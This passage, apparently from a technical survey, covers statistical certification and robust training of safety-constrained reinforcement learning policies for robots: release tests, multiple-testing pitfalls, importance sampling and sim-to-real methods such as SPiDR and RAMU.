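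The experiments covered twelve policies on simulated tasks, with 10,000 episodes per policy, a cost budget of 100, a 5% limit on the failure probability and α = 0.1. An episode also counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task, since a robot that stops at once incurs no cost. Five policies would have passed on cost alone, but only two passed the combined test. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes but did not pass, because the upper confidence bound on its failure probability was 5.10%.

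### How many episodes the test needs

If no episode exceeds the budget, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ᴺ = α. The number of episodes needed is then ln α / ln(1 − δ), rounded up, which is roughly 3/δ at 95% confidence. That is 299 episodes for δ = 0.01 and 29,956 for δ = 0.0001. *ProbTest* (2025), a tool for testing programs that behave randomly, uses the same calculation. It ran 299 or 2,995 tests on trained agents, depending on the property, and found a violation at least 99% of the time when the estimated failure rate was above the limit.

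A single violation raises the number of episodes required for δ = 0.01 from 299 to 473. The table also shows how often a good policy would pass if the developer fixes the numbers of episodes and permitted violations in advance.

| Violations permitted | Episodes needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.005 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
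| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The shortest test, which permits no violations, will fail a policy that violates half as often as the limit allows nearly four times in five. To reduce this risk, the developer can run a longer test that permits some violations, or train the policy to a much lower violation rate than the one to be certified. The longer test needs many more episodes if the observed violation rate is close to the limit. For a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes are enough with no failures, but 2,275 are necessary with 100 failures, a rate of 4.4%.

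Some published guarantees need far fewer episodes because they are weaker. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) freezes a policy, runs 19 fresh episodes and scores each for stability. With probability at least 95%, the next episode's score is no worse than the worst of the 19. That probability is an average over all the sets of 19 episodes the developer might have drawn, so it is not a 95% confidence limit on the policy's violation rate. At that confidence level, 19 episodes without a violation show only that the rate is at most 14.6%.

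### How risk accumulates in use

A per-episode limit on the violation probability can sound stricter than it is. At a limit of δ = 0.01, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent episodes can be as high as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At δ = 0.0001, it can reach the same level after 10,000 episodes, or ten days for a fleet making 1,000 trips a day.

The developer can work backwards from the period of use. To keep the chance of any violation in 10,000 trips below 5%, the violation probability per trip must be at most about 0.000005. Certifying this bound at 95% confidence takes about 584,000 episodes without a violation, or 58 times the number of trips in the period. This ratio is nearly the same for any long period. Physical testing on this scale is rarely possible, so a developer with such a requirement must rely on simulation or on one of the methods below that use extra assumptions.

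### Errors that invalidate a certificate

Testing several candidates and releasing the best raises the chance that an unsafe policy passes. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate policies whose true violation probabilities are all just above 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of candidates. With α/20 = 0.0025, each candidate needs 597 episodes without a violation instead of 299. Choosing a candidate on one set of episodes and testing only that one on a fresh set takes fewer episodes.

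A developer who repairs a failed policy and tests it again is also testing several candidates. If the number of attempts is unknown in advance, the developer can allow an error of α/2 for the first attempt, α/4 for the second, α/8 for the third and so on, since these never add up to more than α. For δ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the first three attempts need 368, 437 and 505 episodes without a violation, respectively.

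GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but each look at the results gives the policy another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a developer plans 299 episodes but extends the test to 473 after one violation and to 628 after two. A policy with a violation probability of exactly 1% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

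*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) proposes a Bayesian test that runs episodes until there is high enough computed confidence that the policy meets its limit or that it does not. The test starts from the assumption that all violation probabilities are equally likely. For the limits above, it would accept a policy after 298 episodes with no violations, 472 with one or 627 with two. It therefore has the same weakness for a policy close to the limit, although its stated error probability is correct on average if the starting assumption is true.

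Developers who want to monitor results continuously need a bound that holds at all steps simultaneously. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such a bound on a policy's reward at each of 2,000 steps, and the bound held at every step in 218 of 220 runs.

**Reusing training episodes.** A policy's violation rate is usually lower on its training episodes than on new ones, because training adapts the policy to those episodes. The same applies to episodes the developer used to choose a setting or decide when to stop training. A test in a simulator therefore needs new random seeds.

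The certificate applies to one fixed policy, and a seemingly minor change after certification can alter the failure rate considerably. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot that switches to a specialist policy when a risk score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, with both policies unchanged, cut the estimated failure rate from 0.024% to 0.015%. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 would have invalidated any certificate based on the lower rate.

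**Dependence between episodes.** The binomial formula assumes that episodes are independent, but ten trips on the same rainy day are not. If N episodes have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured rate is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large as for independent episodes. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten test trips on each of 30 days, with a correlation of 0.2 between trips on the same day and none between days. The 300 trips then contain about as much information as 107 independent ones. If none exceeds the budget, the upper limit is roughly 2.8%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trips.

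In a simulator, GS and colleagues make test episodes independent by resetting the environment and drawing a new starting state and new disturbances for each one. On a real robot, wear and battery charge carry over between episodes, so the developer should spread the tests over many days, places and machines. The certificate also covers only the conditions present in the test episodes, so changed conditions require new tests.

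### Certified data and certified policies

A developer who cannot run the policy before release may want to certify it from recorded data. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, show how much a certificate on the data can establish. They assume that the developer has recorded episodes but no reliable cost function. The only safety labels come from a person, who compares short clips to say which looks safer and judges whether each of 200 complete episodes exceeded the cost budget. In the experiments, the benchmark's own cost function provides these labels.

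The procedure trains a neural network on the comparisons to score states for safety, then gives each recorded episode the average score of its states. It keeps the episodes above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them. To set the threshold, it uses the 200 judgements to test whether few enough of the top-scoring 15% of episodes are unsafe, then tests larger selections, up to the top 70%, and stops at the first failure. If the first test fails, it issues no certificate.

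Because the order is fixed in advance, each test can use the full error α. A false certificate can occur only if the first selection that is not clean enough passes its test, which has probability at most α. On one task, this method issued a certificate in 65% of repetitions, compared with 30% for the Bonferroni correction. A developer can test candidate policies in the same way, from the most cautious to the boldest.

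With the main settings, the certificate means that at most 25% of the selected episodes are over budget, with an error of α = 0.1. It covers the training data, not the policy that learns from them. Across fifteen simulated tasks, the procedure issued a certificate on four, while the trained policies kept their average cost within budget on twelve. For a simulated swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Policies that imitated only episodes known to be safe still exceeded the budget on three of twenty tasks, partly because imitation is imperfect.

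Haroon and Fleming also found that a certificate deserves less trust when the procedure rarely issues one. The error α limits the chance that a run of the procedure issues a wrong certificate. Among the certificates issued, the share that is wrong can be as high as α divided by the chance of issuing one. On the task where 65% of repetitions produced a certificate, 7% of the certificates were wrong. On another task, fewer than 1% of repetitions produced one, and every one was wrong. Likewise, if most of a developer's policies fail a release test, a pass deserves less trust.

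They therefore also tested the policies directly. For each task, they trained five policies, ran each for 100 episodes, and computed a Clopper–Pearson limit from all 500 episodes. They then ran 2,000 fresh episodes with each policy to bound its expected cost. The table shows six of the fifteen tasks, with α = 0.1 in both tests.

| Task | Budget | Average cost | Upper limit on expected cost | Upper limit on violation probability |
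|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 20 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.5% |
| Car, reaching goals (easier) | 25 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 11.7% |
| Point robot, reaching goals (harder) | 25 | 18.5 | 24.0 | 31.8% |
| Car, pressing buttons (harder) | 25 | 18.4 | 26.1 | 24.8% |
| Point robot, circling (easier) | 25 | 21.0 | 65.8 | 28.9% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 20 | 59.7 | 221.3 | 42.7% |

The expected-cost test certified ten of the fifteen tasks for all five policies, but only the ant would meet a violation limit of δ = 0.01. The point robot in the third row has a certificate for its expected cost, even though the data cannot rule out a violation in almost a third of its episodes. Because the 500 episodes are pooled, the last column describes a policy picked at random from the five, so a developer who releases one policy should test that one separately. For the circling robot, three of the policies had average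 costs below 8, while the other two had 28 and 59.

Bounding the expected cost took more episodes than the violation test because a rare episode with a very high cost can raise the average greatly. Haroon and Fleming assumed only that an episode's cost lies between 0 and 1,000. They used the Maurer–Pontil bound, which adds a term proportional to this range to the measured average. The term is about 71 after 100 episodes, nearly three times the budget, and about 3.5 after 2,000. The violation test avoids this problem because it counts each episode as 0 or 1.

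### A bound from the design data

Holding back episodes for a test leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use all the data for design and still obtain a bound on the violation probability. The data are N independent scenarios, for example N recordings of the wind during a drone flight. The method works with any training algorithm.

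The method starts with an initial policy and tries it on every scenario. If the policy fails on any, the method moves the scenario where it does worst to a training list, trains a new policy on that list, and tries the new policy on all the remaining scenarios. It repeats this until the policy succeeds on every scenario outside the list. The bound on the failure probability depends on N, on α and on the length of the list.

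A short list means that the policy learned from few scenarios and then succeeded on all the others, which served as a kind of test. The bound includes a penalty because the method also used these scenarios to choose which one to add, so they are not a fresh test. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.45% if the initial policy succeeds on every scenario, compared with 0.30% for an ordinary test with 1,000 successes. If the list grows to ten scenarios, the bound rises to about 2.2%.

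On a simple control task with 128 scenarios, Paccagnan and colleagues obtained an average upper bound of 29.4% on the failure probability, which was actually 16.4%. For a simulated drone that had to reach a target and avoid obstacles, their method used 50 recorded disturbances to guarantee an average success rate of 64%. An established method that first builds a guaranteed model of the drone's motion reached 38%. Both of their results are far from a failure limit of 1%, so the method is more useful for getting a first guarantee from little data than for certifying that failures are very rare.

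It also assumes that the developer can rerun each scenario with a new policy. This works for wind, which does not depend on what the drone does. Recordings of pedestrians are less suitable, because people would have moved differently if the robot had.

### Reusing records from another policy

*Off-policy evaluation* uses episodes recorded under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. It gives each episode a weight W, the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. To estimate the violation probability, it averages W over all episodes, counting non-violating episodes as zero. A confidence bound on this average can replace some or all of the new tests.

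The method assumes that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, that the developer knows those chances, and that the environment has not changed. Long episodes make the weights unstable. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 100-step episode, that episode's weight is about 13,800 and can dominate the average. Off-policy evaluation therefore suits short episodes and new policies that differ little from the old one.

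*Seldonian algorithms*, named by Philip Thomas and colleagues in 2019, build the release test into training. The user supplies a constraint and the maximum acceptable probability α of returning a policy that violates it. The algorithm divides the data in two, uses the first part to choose a candidate policy that is predicted to pass, and tests this candidate once on the second part. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". The guarantee assumes that the held-out data are independent and representative of deployment. If the data come from an old policy, it also requires the assumptions of off-policy evaluation. The guarantee no longer holds if the user keeps rerunning the algorithm on the same data until it returns a policy.

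### Searching for rare failures

*Importance sampling* tests dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then corrects for this with weights. Suppose the delivery robot makes 1% of its trips during street festivals, exceeds its budget on 20% of those trips, and never exceeds it on other trips. The overall violation probability is 0.002, so 1,000 ordinary test trips would contain about two violations. If the developer runs half of the 1,000 trips during festivals, about 100 exceed the budget. Each festival trip has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.002, the true value. The estimate's typical error falls from about 70% of the true value with ordinary testing to about 10%.

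The developer has to know how common festivals are. If they account for 3% of trips, the true violation probability is three times the estimate. The estimate is also sensitive to unexpected violations on ordinary trips. Because each of these trips has a weight of 1.98, a single violation would double the estimate.

He et al. used importance sampling because their four-legged robot failed only about once in 2,800 ordinary episodes. They trained a neural network to predict which terrain was risky and sampled that terrain more often. They left every type of terrain at least a small chance of being sampled, because the estimate is correct on average only if every scenario that occurs in use can also occur in the test. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if a test samples some kinds of failure too rarely, their weights can become enormous and the estimate can collapse.

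In a second experiment, He and colleagues tested a robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated a failure rate of 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. Because the weights were uneven, the effective sample size was only about 12. The interval came from repeatedly resampling the same 50 trials, so it cannot account for a kind of failure that none of them contained. The Clopper–Pearson limit allows for such unseen failures, but it does not apply to weighted trials. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator for weighted samples with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of tests.

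An *adversarial search* looks for failures without estimating how often they occur. An algorithm varies the disturbances or the behaviour of other road users and directs the search towards episodes that come close to a violation. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two such methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where ordinary random testing had found none.

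One failure refutes the claim that a system never fails. But a search for failures that finds none gives no upper limit on the violation probability, unless the developer assumes that the search would have found any failure that exists. It is therefore best to search before certification, repair any failures found, freeze the new policy, and only then draw the random test episodes.

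## Training for environments that differ from the training one

To prepare a policy for conditions that the release test doesn't cover, the designer first has to specify them as the uncertainty set U, the set of environments in which the policy's expected cost must stay within the budget.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

The simplest kind of set gives a range for each uncertain physical parameter. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) let a simulated robot's mass and friction each vary from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values. To look for the worst combination, they picked eight values of each and tested all 64 pairs. Engineers can check such ranges against measurements, but the set includes only changes that the simulator has a parameter for.

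The second kind of set is a ball around the nominal environment, which contains all transition probabilities within a fixed distance of the nominal ones. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments give to the same event. If a robot slips on 1% of turns on dry pavement and 4% on wet pavement, the distance is 0.03, so a ball of that radius includes the wet pavement. It also includes every other way to move 3% of the probability, such as a 3% chance of landing in the river. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) also covers the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which excludes any outcome that is impossible in the nominal environment, whether it is an absurd case or a new hazard.

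Most work on such balls assumes that they are *rectangular*, meaning that U contains every combination of the permitted changes across states and actions. Without this assumption, finding the best policy is NP-hard even when there is no cost constraint. The drawback of rectangularity is that the worst environment in U can combine the worst permitted changes in every state, and small changes add up over many steps. If the radius allows an extra 1% chance of an accident at each step, a trip of 200 steps ends in an accident with a probability of up to 87%.

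The third kind of set contains disturbances to what the policy observes or does, while the street stays the same. If the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, the robot must keep a measured distance of at least 0.7 metres to be sure of staying 0.5 metres from people. Zubia and colleagues disturbed the robot's actions instead, because this worked best in their preliminary tests.

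The best evidence for the size of U comes from measurements taken where the system will be used. If a company measures pavement grip on 39 independent days, the next day's grip has a 5% chance (2 in 40) of falling outside the measured range. Load limits, manufacturing tolerances and weather records can justify a wider range. If U is a ball, recordings from different seasons give a minimum radius, as with the slipping robot.

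The choice of which parameters to vary during training also matters. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with domain randomisation and tested them in altered environments. When training varied the same parameter as the tests, the policies met their cost budget in 76% of cases. When it varied a different parameter, they met it in 55%, only slightly more than the 51% for training without any variation.

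Training on a wide range of settings does not make up for missing physics either. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated race car with throttle settings between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in steps to 0.1–0.9. The car exceeded its budget every time in a test simulator that modelled tyre forces, which the training simulator left out.

If U is too small, the policy has no protection against the conditions that U omits. For example, if U includes only dry weather, the tunnel at the gorge qualifies, but a flood would put it over budget. Making U too large may leave no policy that qualifies. Adding an earthquake that wrecks all four routes would rule them all out. Zubia and colleagues suggest searching for the largest set that still has a feasible policy. If the robot can stand still at no cost, a feasible policy always exists, but as U grows, the best one may do little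 more than stand still.

### The robust constrained decision process

Adding U to a constrained Markov decision process gives a *robust constrained Markov decision process*:

maximise min { R(π, u) : u ∈ U } subject to max { C(π, u) : u ∈ U } ≤ d.

Here R(π, u) is the expected reward of policy π in environment u. The environment with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost. For example, roadworks on an empty street may delay the delivery robot and lower its reward without adding cost, while a festival may raise the cost but hardly affect the reward.

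This is why the problem is harder than robust or constrained learning alone. In an ordinary CMDP, the Lagrange multiplier λ combines reward and cost into the single reward r − λc. In the robust version, the roadworks are the worst case for reward and the festival is the worst case for cost, so no single environment produces the sum of the two terms. Linear programming also fails, because the worst case is not linear in how often the agent takes each action. Robust learning without a constraint can work backwards from the last step to find the worst transitions for a single quantity, but this fails when two quantities have different worst cases.

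Kitamura and colleagues proved that gradient methods for the Lagrangian can get stuck even when U has only two members. In their example, a change of action improves the objective in one environment and worsens the constraint in the other by the same amount. The two gradients cancel and learning stops, although a better policy exists. The gap to that policy is at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), which is 18.6 for a discount factor of γ = 0.99, where an episode's total is at most 100.

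Their *epigraph method* avoids adding the two gradients. It sets a target reward y and looks for the policy that minimises the larger of two shortfalls:

max { y − worst-case reward, worst-case cost − d }.

If the result is zero or less, the policy meets both the target and the budget, and the algorithm tries a higher target. Otherwise it tries a lower one. Each trial halves the range of possible targets, so ten trials narrow a range of 10 to about 0.01. Each gradient step uses only the gradient of the larger shortfall, so the gradients for the target and the budget can't cancel each other.

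The erratum to the paper explains why this does not always find the best policy. The search can stop at a policy where every small change makes the larger shortfall worse, even though a very different policy would do better. The algorithm then wrongly rejects a target it could have met. Finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even for rectangular sets. This error reduces reward, but any policy the algorithm returns still meets the safety constraint if its worst-case cost was calculated correctly.

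### Memory and sample size

Ganguly and Ghosh showed that a policy needs memory to be optimal in these problems, even with a rectangular set, because the best final action can depend on the cost accumulated so far. They therefore add the remaining budget to the state. A policy with memory also raises the question of whether the environment may change in response to earlier events in the episode.

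Suppose the robot takes the market if the first half of its trip was quiet and the ferry if it was busy, and that quiet and busy starts are equally likely. The market costs 2 in dry weather and 0 in a storm, while the ferry costs 0 in dry weather and 2 in a storm. If storms are equally likely after quiet and busy starts, the expected cost is 1, however common storms are. If the weather may depend on how the trip began, the worst case is dry weather after every quiet start and a storm after every busy one, which raises the expected cost to 2. With a budget of 1, the policy passes under the first reading and fails under the second. Ganguly and Ghosh adopt the second, stricter reading, and any policy that passes under it also passes under the first.

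Their algorithm works backwards through the episode and solves a small linear program for each combination of state, remaining budget and time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs

S × A × H⁵ / ε²

samples from a simulator of the nominal environment. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is both the permitted excess over the budget and the permitted loss of reward. With 100 states, five actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, this gives 1.6 billion samples. Doubling the length of the episode multiplies the number by 32. The simulator must also be able to start from any state.

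This result is compatible with the NP-hardness proof because it compares the policy's reward with an easier benchmark, the reward of the best policy that stays within budget on every possible trajectory. The actual constraint applies only to the average over trajectories. At the gorge, only the detour never has an accident, so the result guarantees only roughly the detour's reward.

### Why averaging over simulators is not enough

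Domain randomisation is much easier to use than these worst-case methods, since the developer only has to run an ordinary algorithm in many simulators. The constraint then applies to the average cost across the simulators. Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 0.5 in nine simulators and 4 in the tenth. The average is 0.85, so the policy satisfies a budget of 1. If the real street resembles the tenth simulator, the expected cost of every trip is four times the budget.

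The developer could constrain the highest cost among the simulators instead, but randomly chosen simulators can miss the dangerous conditions. If 1% of the parameter range is dangerous, 100 random draws have a 37% chance of missing it completely.

Reality may also differ from all the simulators. In an example by As and colleagues, every simulator is almost right, but the trained policy is still unsafe. An action can lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. The probability that it does is 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 in reality. With γ = 0.99, the simulated cost of taking the action is 99 × 0.51 = 50.5. A policy that takes it just meets a budget of 50.5 in training, but its real cost is 51.5. Adding more simulators of the same kind would never reveal this small excess.

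### SPiDR: charging for the simulator's errors

SPiDR (sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation) still averages over randomised simulators, but adds a penalty for the gap between simulator and reality. The size of the penalty follows from how errors build up over an episode.

Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost that remains, in the real environment, when the robot is in state s. From the same state and action, the simulator and reality lead to slightly different next states. Let W be the average distance by which the simulated next states would have to move to match the real ones, known as the Wasserstein distance. If moving the robot by one unit changes V by at most L, the simulator's error in a single step changes the remaining cost by at most L × W. This cost begins one step later, so discounting reduces it to γLW. The same kind of error occurs at every step, and the discounts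 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average gap W.

With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99L. Suppose L is 2 per metre and the simulator misplaces the robot by an average of one centimetre per step. This adds 99 × 2 × 0.01 = 1.98 to the simulated cost. With a budget of 3, the simulated cost must then stay below 1.02, so even a seemingly accurate simulator can have errors that use up most of the budget.

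The gap is averaged over the states that the policy visits in simulation, so the policy can reduce the penalty by avoiding states where the simulator is inaccurate. Lowering the budget lacks this advantage because a lower budget is equally strict everywhere. When As and colleagues tried lowering it for a real race car, the car exceeded its real budget even with a training budget of zero. The algorithm also never found a policy that met the zero budget in simulation.

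### Estimating the gap from disagreement

The developer cannot calculate the charge directly, because both L and W depend on the real environment. SPiDR therefore runs several simulators from the same state and action and measures how much they disagree. The measure, v, is the variance of the predicted next positions, speeds and other state variables, added together. Each step then costs

c + (penalty weight) × v.

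In a simulated pole-balancing task, the disagreement was greatest near the upright position, where a small push can tip the pole either way.

As and colleagues proved that the safety guarantee holds if the penalty is at least as large as the true charge. Whether disagreement achieves this depends on three further assumptions: the real environment is close to the mixture of simulators, the set of states is bounded, and the predictions always differ by some minimum amount. Their bound on the gap also includes a term for the distance between the real environment and the mixture, and this term does not shrink as simulators are added.

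The method can fail when the simulators agree and are all wrong. If none of them models wet leaves, they may all predict that the robot stops within 1 metre when it needs 1.2 metres. The disagreement is then zero even though the gap is 0.2 metres. The method can also be too cautious, because random noise in the simulators raises v even when they describe reality perfectly.

The developer also has to choose the penalty weight. As and colleagues recommend starting with a weight that makes the penalty about as large as the cost itself. The developer then runs the policy on the real machine and lowers the weight until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the initial weight was large enough. In later runs, the developer uses real data to reduce the safety margin, so the final policy needs a fresh test.

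### SPiDR on two robots and six benchmarks

To test SPiDR, As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation and then ran them on two real machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and harder collisions incurred a higher cost. A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, had to follow steering commands and incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range. They trained with five random seeds and ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

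With ordinary domain randomisation, both machines met their budgets in simulation but greatly exceeded them in reality, whereas with SPiDR both stayed within budget. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because it drove more cautiously and didn't overshoot the goal. On the Go1, reward fell by about the same amount between simulation and reality with both methods.

SPiDR also met the constraint on all six simulated tasks in which the test dynamics differed from those in training, while domain randomisation and training in a single simulator violated it on all six. On the race-car task, whose training simulator lacked tyre forces, SPiDR was the only method to meet the constraint. Disagreement among simulators was therefore a good enough guide to safety on that task, even though all of them left out the same physics. In the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators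 used to measure disagreement, eight were enough, and using up to 32 added little training time.

These results concern average costs, not violation probabilities.

### RAMU: giving more weight to bad outcomes

Queeney and Benosman's RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty) trains with data from one environment, so developers can use it without a simulator that has adjustable parameters. For each recorded step, it creates five altered versions of the robot's movement by scaling the change in each state variable by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. It then predicts the remaining cost after each version and averages the predictions, giving higher costs more weight. In the main experiments, the weights were about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, from the highest cost to the lowest.

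If the five predictions are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the ordinary average is 1.6, RAMU's is 2.4 and the worst case is 4. Queeney and Benosman proved that RAMU's weighting protects against bad conditions being more common than the designer assumed, up to a limit. This guarantee is weaker than the robustness requirement, which applies even if the real environment is the worst one in U.

The RAMU tests used five simulated tasks with a safety-cost budget of 100 over 1,000 steps. RAMU's policies met the budget in 80% of cases, against 51% for standard safe reinforcement learning, and incurred about half the average safety cost. With equal weights, RAMU still met the budget in 74% of cases, so most of the improvement came from altering the movements rather than from how they were weighted. Adversarial training reached 82%, but it had a second policy choose harmful actions 5% of the time, which would be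 dangerous if training took place on a real machine.

As and colleagues also tested RAMU on the real Go1. It followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison favours SPiDR, because they ran RAMU with its default settings and trained it in a single simulator. They suggest that adding domain randomisation to RAMU might help.

### Training with disturbed actions

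Zubia and colleagues also wanted to protect an agent that keeps learning in the new environment. They first train a policy called the guide to move around safely, without a task and with random noise added to its actions. A second policy, the student, then learns the task in the changed environment. If a cost occurs, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode.

The researchers proved that a guide remains safe after moving to a different environment if it was safe in every environment within a large enough distance of the training one. No general formula gives the distance that a given amount of noise covers, so they measured the guides' costs across the 64 combinations of mass and friction. The table shows the highest expected cost for guides trained with random noise.

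| Share of noise in each action | One hazard (budget 5) | Five hazards (budget 8) | Eight hazards and eight vases (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |

With a noise share of 0.29, the worst-case cost fell by more than 99% in the first task but rose by 60% in the third. Only two guides, both in the first task, met their budget in all 64 combinations. None did so in the other two tasks, even when adversarial disturbances or a bonus for varied actions replaced the random noise. Zubia and colleagues caution that each figure comes from a single batch of guides, so the table does not show which noise level is best. A developer using this method has to measure each guide's worst-case cost, because the noise level does not predict it.

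A robust guide does not always help the student learn. A guide that never moves is safe everywhere but gives the student nothing to learn from, and some guides that were robust in training reduced the student's costs very little in the hardest conditions. However, one guide trained with a noise share of 0.29 removed almost all the excess cost of the student's first training epoch when the robot was heaviest and friction was lowest.

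### Limiting the highest cost of a single step

Zhao and colleagues limited the highest cost of any single step in an episode. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the expected value of this peak cost across all environments in U.

They first showed that Lagrange multipliers can fail for peak costs even in a single environment. In their example, an agent chooses at each step between stopping, for a reward of 4 and no cost, and continuing, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on the expected peak is 0.4. If the agent must use the same probabilities at every step, its best permitted policy stops with probability 0.2 and earns 25.7. Maximizing the Lagrangian never produces this policy. Depending on the penalty, the result is either to continue forever, for a reward of 80 and a peak of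 0.5, or to stop at once, for a reward of 4. The method estimates the best achievable reward as 64.8 instead of 25.7.

An agent with memory can achieve 64.8. It decides once, at the start, whether to continue forever, with probability 0.8, or stop immediately, with probability 0.2. The expected peak is again 0.4, so the gap in this example comes from making the agent choose afresh at every step. With either policy, 80% of episodes have a peak of 0.5, above the limit. The constraint allows this because it applies only to the average peak. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that their formulation matches a strict limit on the peak only when nothing is random.

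Mukhopadhyay and colleagues adapt a method from *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025). Like the epigraph method, it minimizes the larger of two quantities, which here are the worst-case loss of reward divided by a large constant and the worst-case excess over the limit. The constant is fixed, so the method doesn't need to search over targets. The best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most 1/(1 − γ) divided by the constant, which is 0.1 when γ = 0.99 and the constant is 1,000. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues have not proved that their training algorithm finds this policy.

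The tests of the algorithm used two simulated tasks with random changes in gravity. The first task was to balance a pole on a moving cart while keeping the peak cost within a limit of 2. The noise in gravity was four times as large in the test as in training (2.0 against 0.5). The algorithm's policy had a peak cost of zero, while a Lagrange-multiplier method exceeded the limit. However, a policy trained with the new objective under normal gravity also stayed within the limit, so the gain in safety may come mainly from the objective.

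In the second task, a running robot incurred a cost when it commanded a joint torque above 0.5, and the limit on the excess was 0.1. The method met the limit and earned the highest reward in the test. This is weak evidence of robust safety because the cost depends only on the robot's own commands, so capping every command at 0.6 would meet the limit under any gravity. The noise was also lower in testing (1.5) than in training (2.0).

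### Keeping a violation limit when the dynamics change

The methods above limit an average in each environment. A designer who also needs a low violation probability after a shift has to account for how much the shift can raise it. If the real transition probabilities differ from those in training by a total variation distance of at most Δ at every step, the violation probability over T steps rises by at most T × Δ. With Δ = 0.0001 and 500 steps, the increase could be as large as 0.05, five times a limit of δ = 0.01.

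*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) derives a more specific bound for machines with two levels of control. In the paper's example, a policy tells a small four-rotor drone how far to tilt, and a separate controller carries out the command. The policy trains in a simplified simulator where the drone tilts instantly. On the full system, the probability of leaving the safe region is at most δ plus a term for the controller's errors. This term grows with the initial error in the tilt and with the total change in the commands during the flight. The designer can reduce it with a faster controller or a policy that gives smoother commands.

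The bound does not grow with the length of the flight as long as the total change in the commands stays bounded. The bound assumes that the simplified simulator predicts the drone's motion correctly whenever the tilt is correct. Wind that the simulator leaves out would violate this assumption, so the designer would have to add a separate allowance for it.

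## Testing safety under shift and correcting actions at run time

A developer still has to test a policy trained for changed conditions, because the simulators, uncertainty sets and penalty weights used in training may be wrong. The binomial release test alone is not enough, because it covers only the conditions in its own episodes.

### A test procedure for changed conditions

1. List the factors that may change, such as wind, sensor noise or crowd density, with a range for each. Keep some environments out of training and out of every decision about the policy.
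2. Freeze the policy together with any safety filter.
3. Change one factor at a time, moving outwards from its training value, to find out which factors matter.
4. Change several factors together, since a policy may cope with each one alone and fail when they coincide.
5. Report the average cost and the violation rate for each environment, then for the worst environment and for the average over all of them.
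6. Mark where on each range the policy stops meeting its constraint, and restrict its use to conditions short of that point.

Held-out environments are a weak test if they lie between the training ones. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) describe an agent trained with goals on the black squares of a chessboard. A goal on a white square is new, but the agent can reach it by combining what it learned for the neighbouring squares. In their own experiments, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map in training and mostly near the edge in testing, so the agent had to extrapolate.

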